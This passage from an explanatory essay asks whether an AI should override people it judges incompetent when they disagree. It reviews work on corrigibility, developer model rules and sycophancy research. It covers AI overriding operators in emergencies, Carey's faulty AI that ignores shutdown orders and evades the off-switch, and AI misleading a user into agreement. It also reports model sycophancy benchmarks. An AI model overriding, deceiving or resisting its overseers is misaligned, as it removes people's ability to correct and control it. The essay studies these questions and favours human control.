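Disagreement is evidence that somebody is wrong, and often it is the human. In the first example, people would act on the right answer 80% of the time if the AI always deferred to them, and 90% of the time if it always overrode them. Ms Reid might also be drunk, or somebody might have stolen her password.

Some mistakes could also do far more harm than deleting files. Critch and Krueger imagine an AI that manages a city's electrical grid and defers to one person who decides to shut it down, which could cause many people to suffer or die. They also point out that switching an AI off isn't always safe, since someone has to take over the controls of a self-driving car or an aircraft.

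These are strong arguments against making every AI obey every order from anyone, but weaker ones for letting an AI judge competence whenever somebody objects. A carmaker can decide beforehand that children may not take the controls. A city can require two authorised engineers to confirm any grid shutdown, whether or not the AI agrees. These rules would prevent much of the harm without depending on the AI's opinion of the person giving the order.

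They wouldn't cover every emergency, though. If one mistaken engineer has the authority to shut down the grid and there is no time to reach anyone else, an AI that defers could let people die whom it might have saved. Critch and Krueger propose experiments to find a balance between deference and autonomy that reduces the risk of the worst outcomes. Until someone can reliably tell when the AI is right, an AI with the power to override people in such cases would also be able to override them when it is causing the emergency itself.

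### Four possible remedies

One remedy is to fix the test before anyone hears the answer. Jain and colleagues did something like this by letting the AI's verdict stand when its confidence was above 0.62 and using the human verdict otherwise. Since the rule ignored whether the two agreed, a human couldn't lose a decision by disagreeing. Accuracy rose to 89.3%, from 87.7% for the AI alone. (They chose the cutoff because it worked well on the same sentences, so it might do slightly less well on new ones.)

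The company could decide in advance what a manager needs to know before deciding about old files, such as what they contain and whether there is a backup. The AI would ask her about these things before asking for her decision. This would help, but an AI that could guess her decision from her answers might still mark them more harshly if it disagreed.

The company could also check approvals at the same rate as objections. This would reveal managers who approve whatever the AI proposes without reading it, but it could also give the AI more power to override people if it may decide for itself whenever a manager fails the check. Suppose a competent manager makes 100 decisions, 26 of them objections, and the check wrongly fails her 10% of the time. Checking only her objections would wrongly disqualify her from two or three decisions, while checking everything would disqualify her from ten.

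To prevent this, a failed check on an approval should stop the AI from acting until someone else has reviewed the question. It shouldn't let the AI choose for itself, and it shouldn't count against the manager the next time she objects. The consent procedure for research on Parkinson's disease likewise checks agreement but respects refusal. Pausing is less attractive where doing nothing is dangerous, as it may be on a power grid.

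With an outside assessor, the AI that makes a recommendation would not also judge whether the manager is competent. The assessor could be a person or a different AI system, but another copy of the same model would be a poor choice. The company would also need to send the assessor some cases in which the manager approved the AI's recommendation, and accept a finding that she is competent. If it didn't accept that finding, the AI could keep asking for new opinions until someone doubted her, as a surgical team might when it wants a different answer. These rules come from the clinical evidence, and Hadfield-Menell, Milli and their colleagues don't test them.

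Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers the reverse question of when people should defer to an AI. He argues that people should treat its output as one reason among others, and withhold or reconsider deference when a comparably reliable authority disagrees with it. By that standard, an experienced manager's objection is a reason to doubt the AI, even though the AI may treat it as a reason to doubt her.

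Developers could instead deny the AI any power to override people because it judges them incompetent. Carey (2017) gives the clearest argument for this in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. He imagines an AI with a 10% chance of having a programming error that makes it see a serious harm as a benefit. The AI's uncertainty about the human's preferences doesn't help, because the error affects how it values every possibility. In 5% of cases it ignores an order to shut down and causes a loss of 50. The human can never gain more than 2, so her expected result is negative whatever she does.

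If the programmers hard-code the AI to obey a shutdown order, its human principal can get an expected result of 0.9 by asking for a safe action first and then shutting the AI down. But a faulty AI will avoid the situation where the shutdown button works if it can, which removes the protection. Carey's argument suggests that a rule against overriding people's decisions on grounds of competence also has to cover ways around it, such as not asking them in the first place.

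An AI that can't overrule Ms Reid could also get around the rule by misleading her until she agrees, leaving no disagreement for anyone to investigate. *Human Control* (2023) addresses this by requiring an AI to follow the human's instructions fully and not to inappropriately influence her decision to stop it. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) goes further by proposing that responsiveness to human control be the AI's only goal. Such an AI's actions should be visible, understandable and easy to reverse, so it would probably archive the files instead of deleting them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that an AI could explain its plan and ask for approval before doing anything consequential.

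If an AI has no power to override a human, her mistakes stand, and in the first example she is wrong in 18 of the 26 disagreements. But the AI can still explain why it disagrees, and many of those mistakes will be minor or reversible. Denying the AI that power seems the best default for now, because the other remedies all require somebody to measure a principal's competence, and nobody yet knows how to do that well.

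### What developers tell their models to do

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, its current statement of how it wants its AI model, Claude, to behave. It says Claude should not undermine "appropriately sanctioned humans" who act as a check on AI, for instance by telling it to stop, even if Claude is confident in its reasoning. Anthropic explains that training is imperfect, so a model may have harmful values or mistaken views that people need to find and correct. The disagreement arithmetic supports this, since an overconfident AI will judge itself most justified in overriding people when it shouldn't.

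Under the rule, Claude may refuse to help a user, or even Anthropic, but it may not pretend to help while secretly doing a bad job. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage saying that Claude can keep its reasons for declining to itself but should be open about not helping. An AI that refuses openly, unlike one that overrides her, leaves Ms Reid free to find someone else to do the work.

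Anthropic also wants Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. This resembles the presumption of capacity, although Anthropic doesn't make the comparison. The rule about oversight depends on whether a person has the authority to stop Claude, not on how well she reasons, so doubts about her reasoning don't justify ignoring her. A smaller risk remains, because an AI might start to doubt a person's authority only when she tells it to stop. Developers could use the same remedies as for doubts about competence, by deciding in advance who has authority and checking it when people approve as well as when they object.

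The Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, also relies on authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" for deciding which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* adds that the framework gives priority to user and developer control, within set boundaries. If Ms Reid and the company's developers give conflicting instructions, the model should work out whose takes priority, without having to decide which of them is more competent. This ranking doesn't show whether Ms Reid understood what she approved, so a company that wants to know will still have to ask her.

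## Tests of how language models treat agreement and disagreement

Most research on how language models (the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) handle disagreement concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to put agreeing with or flattering a user ahead of accuracy. This is the opposite of doubting people who object. A sycophantic AI that had recommended deleting Ms Reid's files would withdraw even a sound recommendation as soon as she objected, without questioning whether she was fit to decide.

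But if she approved the deletion because she wrongly believed the files were duplicates, the same AI would delete them, much as a surgeon might rely on a signature from a patient who hasn't understood the operation. An AI that doubted only people who objected would make the same mistake, so the two faults lead to different behavior only when the principal objects.

### How often models give way

In the simplest tests, a researcher asks a question, challenges the model's answer and records whether the answer changes. *Not One Belief* (2026) reviews earlier work, including an experiment in which just asking "Are you sure?" made models change their answers and lowered their accuracy. Another group traced sycophancy partly to training on human ratings, because the raters rewarded agreement.

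*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) measures sycophancy only on questions that the model answers correctly both before and after the answer options are reordered. The sycophancy rate is the share of these questions for which at least one wrong opinion from a user can change the model's answer. Repeating the opinion over several rounds raised the rate in all three models tested.

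A measure that starts only from correct answers can't distinguish a spineless model from one that listens. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) therefore separates regressive sycophancy, where a rebuttal turns a right answer into a wrong one, from progressive sycophancy, where it turns a wrong answer into a right one. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) calls the corresponding rates the cave rate, $k$, and the correction rate, $c$, and measures them after a challenge that contains no information. If the model was right a share $a$ of the time before the challenge, its accuracy changes by

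$$(1-a)c - ak$$

which is positive when $a < c/(c+k)$. Suppose a model corrects 40% of its wrong answers and abandons 10% of its right ones. The threshold is then 80%. A model that was right 70% of the time gains 5 percentage points from the challenge, and one that was right 90% of the time loses 5. So even an objection without reasons can help, particularly when the AI is often wrong.

When researchers let models write a full reply before giving a final answer, the correction rate rose by 6 to 31 percentage points, while the cave rate changed far less. Tests that require an immediate answer may therefore make objections look more harmful than they are.

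In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), every model gave way less often when its first answer was correct, whatever the kind of rebuttal, so the models weren't responding only to pressure. But the most persuasive rebuttal simply sounded sure, and its correction rate of 17.1% was among the worst, so a manager who sounds certain may get her way more often than one who is right.

### Current models under sustained pressure

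Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight recent models in longer conversations. An AI playing the user sent five messages, adapting its arguments and pressure to the model's replies. Another AI judged from each transcript whether the model had failed, for example by endorsing an unsupported claim or abandoning a sound position because the user insisted. Failure rates over 390 sycophancy scenarios ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The other models were GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3, Claude Fable 5.1 and the last three in the table below.

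For four of the models, the researchers also wrote instructions asking for both accuracy and warmth:

| Model | Failure rate with ordinary instructions | With instructions for accuracy and warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 24.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 8.2% |

These rates come from deliberately difficult conversations, so ordinary users would probably see fewer failures. The researchers built each scenario twice, and if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one version, they kept that one, which makes the comparison a little unfair to DeepSeek. They also adjusted the new instructions to do well on their own scoring rules.

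The most common failure was giving up a supported position when the user merely insisted, which happened in 33% of the sycophancy conversations on average. Instructing the models to put accuracy first cut this to 5%. So a company can greatly change how its AI responds to objections by changing the AI's instructions.

Under those stricter instructions, all eight models failed more often to acknowledge what users had shared about their feelings and circumstances. Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. Pulipaka and colleagues also had a rule against taking decisions away from users, which a model broke if, for example, it refused further help until the user took its advice. No model broke this rule in more than three conversations in any run, and none refused to revise its view when new evidence called for it.

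These results are mildly reassuring about chatbots, but a chatbot that can only talk has little opportunity to override anyone, and the tests didn't cover AI systems that use tools. The rule also concerned respect for people's choices, not judgments of their competence. A model could rate a user incompetent without saying so, or openly question her competence, and still leave the decision to her.

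A model that is rarely sycophantic on one subject may also be sycophantic far more often on another. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that can interpret images. One model's reasoning was sycophantic in 95.7% of cases when users pressed it repeatedly about pathology images, but in 0.9% on another set of questions. Another model's rate for the pathology images was 26.5%.

### Sticking to a first answer

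In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found that models can trust their own answers too much, not only too little as sycophancy would suggest. The researchers asked models which of two figures was the latitude of a city. They then either gave the model no advice or told it that another AI, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had chosen the same answer or the opposite one. This adviser was fictitious. The researchers sometimes hid the model's first answer from it.

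Most of the analysis concerns Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model. When it couldn't see its first answer, it overreacted to opposing advice. With two options, an ideal reasoner should switch only if it is less sure of its own answer than the adviser is accurate. Gemma switched much more readily:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal reasoner switches when less sure than | Gemma switched more often than not when less sure than |
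|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma usually deferred to an adviser that was right half the time, no better than a coin toss, unless Gemma was fairly confident. Opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have, and supporting advice about 1.1 times as far. If Gemma misjudged the adviser's reliability, it treated the adviser as more reliable when the adviser disagreed, which is the opposite of treating disagreement as a sign of incompetence.

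Gemma changed its answer after opposing advice 39% of the time when it could see its first answer, compared with 85% when that answer was hidden. Seeing the answer made no significant difference when the researchers attributed it to a different model. The effect therefore depended on Gemma treating the answer as its own, rather than on copying whatever answer was visible.

When Gemma could see its first answer, its tendency to stick to that answer slightly outweighed its tendency to defer to advice. After opposing advice, it was on average about 9 percentage points more confident in its first answer than an ideal reasoner would have been. This condition is the closest to Ms Reid's case, because an AI that has just told her to delete her files can normally see that recommendation when she objects. The experiment suggests that the AI might stick to its recommendation. It doesn't suggest that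 the AI would doubt Ms Reid herself, because the researchers told Gemma how accurate the adviser was and measured only its confidence in the answer.

When Gemma could see its first answer and the adviser agreed, it never changed that answer, although the researchers had set the difficulty so that about a quarter of first answers would be wrong. It also kept every answer when it had no advice, so the agreement didn't cause this. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma changed about 12% of its answers without advice (a figure implied by the paper's averages) and almost none when the adviser agreed. An ideal reasoner wouldn't switch after agreement either, but a company that wants its AI to check approvals for mistakes will have to ask for that check separately.

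GPT-4o and o1-preview, two older OpenAI models, also stuck to answers they could see. Models have changed a good deal since. The adviser was also described as another AI, which has no authority over the model. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether their account extends to ordinary conversations with users.

### When a model judges its own work

An AI that compares its recommendation with a manager's objection is judging its own work. Researchers study a similar situation by having a language model grade answers, including some it wrote. *UDA* (2025) found that some models rated their own answers higher than other judges did, and others rated them lower, with a bias ranging from −38% to +90% on one standard set of questions. A company would therefore have to test its particular model for this bias.

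A good model may prefer its own answers because they are better, which is easy to mistake for bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates the two by comparing the grades a model gives itself with trusted judgments of the same answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adds that a model that got a hard question wrong may be unable to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote it. It proposes checking how often the judge also prefers a wrong answer from a different model of similar ability. If the judge chose its own wrong answers 60% of the time and the other model's 55% of the time, only 5 percentage points would be favouritism.

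A test of how an AI treats objections needs the same kind of control. An AI that rejects most objections to its own plan may simply be bad at recognising good ones, so the test should also have it judge similar objections to someone else's plan.

Bias in grading answers could lead to bias in judging people, though the two tasks are different. If an AI marks down Ms Reid's objection because it prefers its own recommendation, it may then treat the "weak" objection as evidence that she can't reason. A doctor who takes a refusal as evidence of a lack of insight makes a similar mistake.

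### Language models that assess capacity

Researchers have tried using computers to assess capacity, even though, as *Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence in medical decision making* acknowledges, there is no universal objective standard and the decisions are very personal.

Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, LLaMA 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 44 invented cases about patient autonomy in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*. Six were about capacity and seven about refusing treatment. In one, a 79-year-old man with chest pain refuses help from an ambulance crew. He is in distress but knows who and where he is, and the question is whether the crew should take him to hospital.

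The three models matched the majority view of five physicians in 27, 26 and 22 of the 44 cases, with kappas of 0.32, 0.14 and 0. The answers were yes or no, so Gemini, with 22 matches, did no better than chance. But the models agreed with one another almost as much as the physicians agreed among themselves, with a kappa of 0.73 compared with 0.77. If the physicians were right, the models were evidently making many of the same mistakes, so agreement between two models may be weak evidence that either has judged a patient correctly.

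After Mugu and colleagues revised the models' instructions, the models matched the physicians in 38 to 40 of the 44 cases. The researchers made these revisions using the same cases until they could get no further improvement, so the models might do considerably worse on new ones. The researchers don't give separate results for capacity or refusal.

Newer models did better on a different task. Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 234 summaries of real people whom Turkish courts had referred for assessment (*Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*, 2026). Each model recommended one of several kinds of guardianship or legal adviser, or no guardianship, and the researchers compared its answers with those of a board of three specialists. Kappas for agreement with the board ranged from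 0.60 to 0.73, and Gemini had the highest accuracy, at 86.3%. A model that recommended full guardianship for everyone would have scored 65.8%.

These results don't show that a model could detect incapacity in someone who agrees to treatment without objecting. The summaries already contained the findings of specialists who had examined the person, and the example in the paper includes "impaired insight and judgment". The decisions also concerned guardianship, which can cover most of a person's affairs, while consent to treatment concerns a single choice.

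The models did worst on a milder form of guardianship for people who can't manage because of old age, disability or illness. They were right in only about 30% of these cases, and mostly recommended full guardianship instead. Turkish law allows the milder form only at the person's own request, but the summaries left out requests because the court files didn't reliably record them. Aydogan and colleagues think this partly explains the errors. The omission also means their study can't show whether a person's acceptance or refusal affects a model's verdict.

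A tool for emergency departments more usefully avoids relying on whether the patient agrees or refuses. Sandlin, Arze and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-Supervision Expectation–Maximization Framework for Identifying Decisional Vulnerability in Older Emergency Department Patients*, note that emergency staff typically assess capacity formally only after something alarming, such as a refusal or obvious severe impairment. Using the records of 51,195 patients aged 65 or over, they built a tool that estimates each patient's risk of decisional vulnerability from vital signs, urgency, how the patient arrived and the main complaint. They used ChatGPT only to sort the complaints into categories.

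The tool would flag at most 15% of patients for a closer look. Given one patient who lacked capacity and one who had it, it would rank the first as higher risk about 86% of the time. But "lacked capacity" here means that three clinicians agreed on it after reading records that included some of the information the tool used. The test also left out uncertain cases. At the 15% limit, the tool misses most vulnerable patients. Its advantage is that it can flag patients who haven't refused anything.

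### A direct test

There doesn't seem to be a published experiment that changes only whether a principal agrees with an AI and then measures whether the AI questions her competence. Such an experiment would be cheaper to run than the film experiment with clinicians, because a researcher can give the same model both versions of a case in separate sessions without the first affecting its response to the second.

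In each case, the AI would recommend something, and the manager would explain her thinking and then approve or object. Each case would have two versions that, as in the films, differ only in the final sentence, so her reasons would have to fit either ending. Some managers would reason competently, and others would be clearly confused, for example about whether a backup exists.

The cases should vary what the AI recommends, to separate disagreement from risk. In half of them, the facts should lead it to recommend keeping the files, so that a manager who disagrees wants to delete them. The AI should also produce the recommendation itself, because a model can treat a planted answer differently from its own. When Kumaran and colleagues planted wrong answers to a very easy question, Gemma changed them 74.5% of the time but changed its own visible answers only 8.8% of the time.

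It would be better to read the AI's ordinary replies before asking it to rate the manager's competence. The rating would be the simplest measure, but the question would make the AI consider something it might otherwise have ignored. Raters should distinguish doubt about the decision ("deleting these could be a mistake") from doubt about the person ("you seem confused, so someone else should decide"). A reply usually reveals whether the manager agreed, so an assistant would extract any remarks about her by a fixed rule and remove clues to her choice before the raters scored them. A second measure could record when the AI uses a simulated control that asks another manager to confirm.

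The results might look like this, with invented figures for how often three AIs doubt the manager's competence:

| | Confused, approves | Confused, objects | Competent, approves | Competent, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that checks evenly | 80% | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| AI that questions selectively | 20% | 80% | 2% | 15% |
| Sycophantic AI | 5% | 5% | 1% | 1% |

The gap between approving and objecting would reveal the selective AI. The sycophantic AI misses nearly all the confusion but has no gap, so a researcher who reported only the gap would rate it as highly as the AI that checks evenly.

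If an AI doubted competent managers 5% of the time when they approved and 10% when they objected, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level would take roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.90)}{(0.10-0.05)^2} \approx 430$$

cases of each kind. They should be 430 different cases, since running one case 430 times would mostly show how the AI responds to that manager. Researchers should also repeat the test with the instructions that companies actually use, because instructions made such a large difference to sycophancy.

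Reports of AI agents acting without permission can't replace this test. An agent may ignore an instruction because it is pursuing a goal or has misunderstood what it is allowed to do, without forming any view of the person who gave the instruction. An incident is evidence of selective questioning only if the records show that the agent judged the person incompetent because she disagreed.
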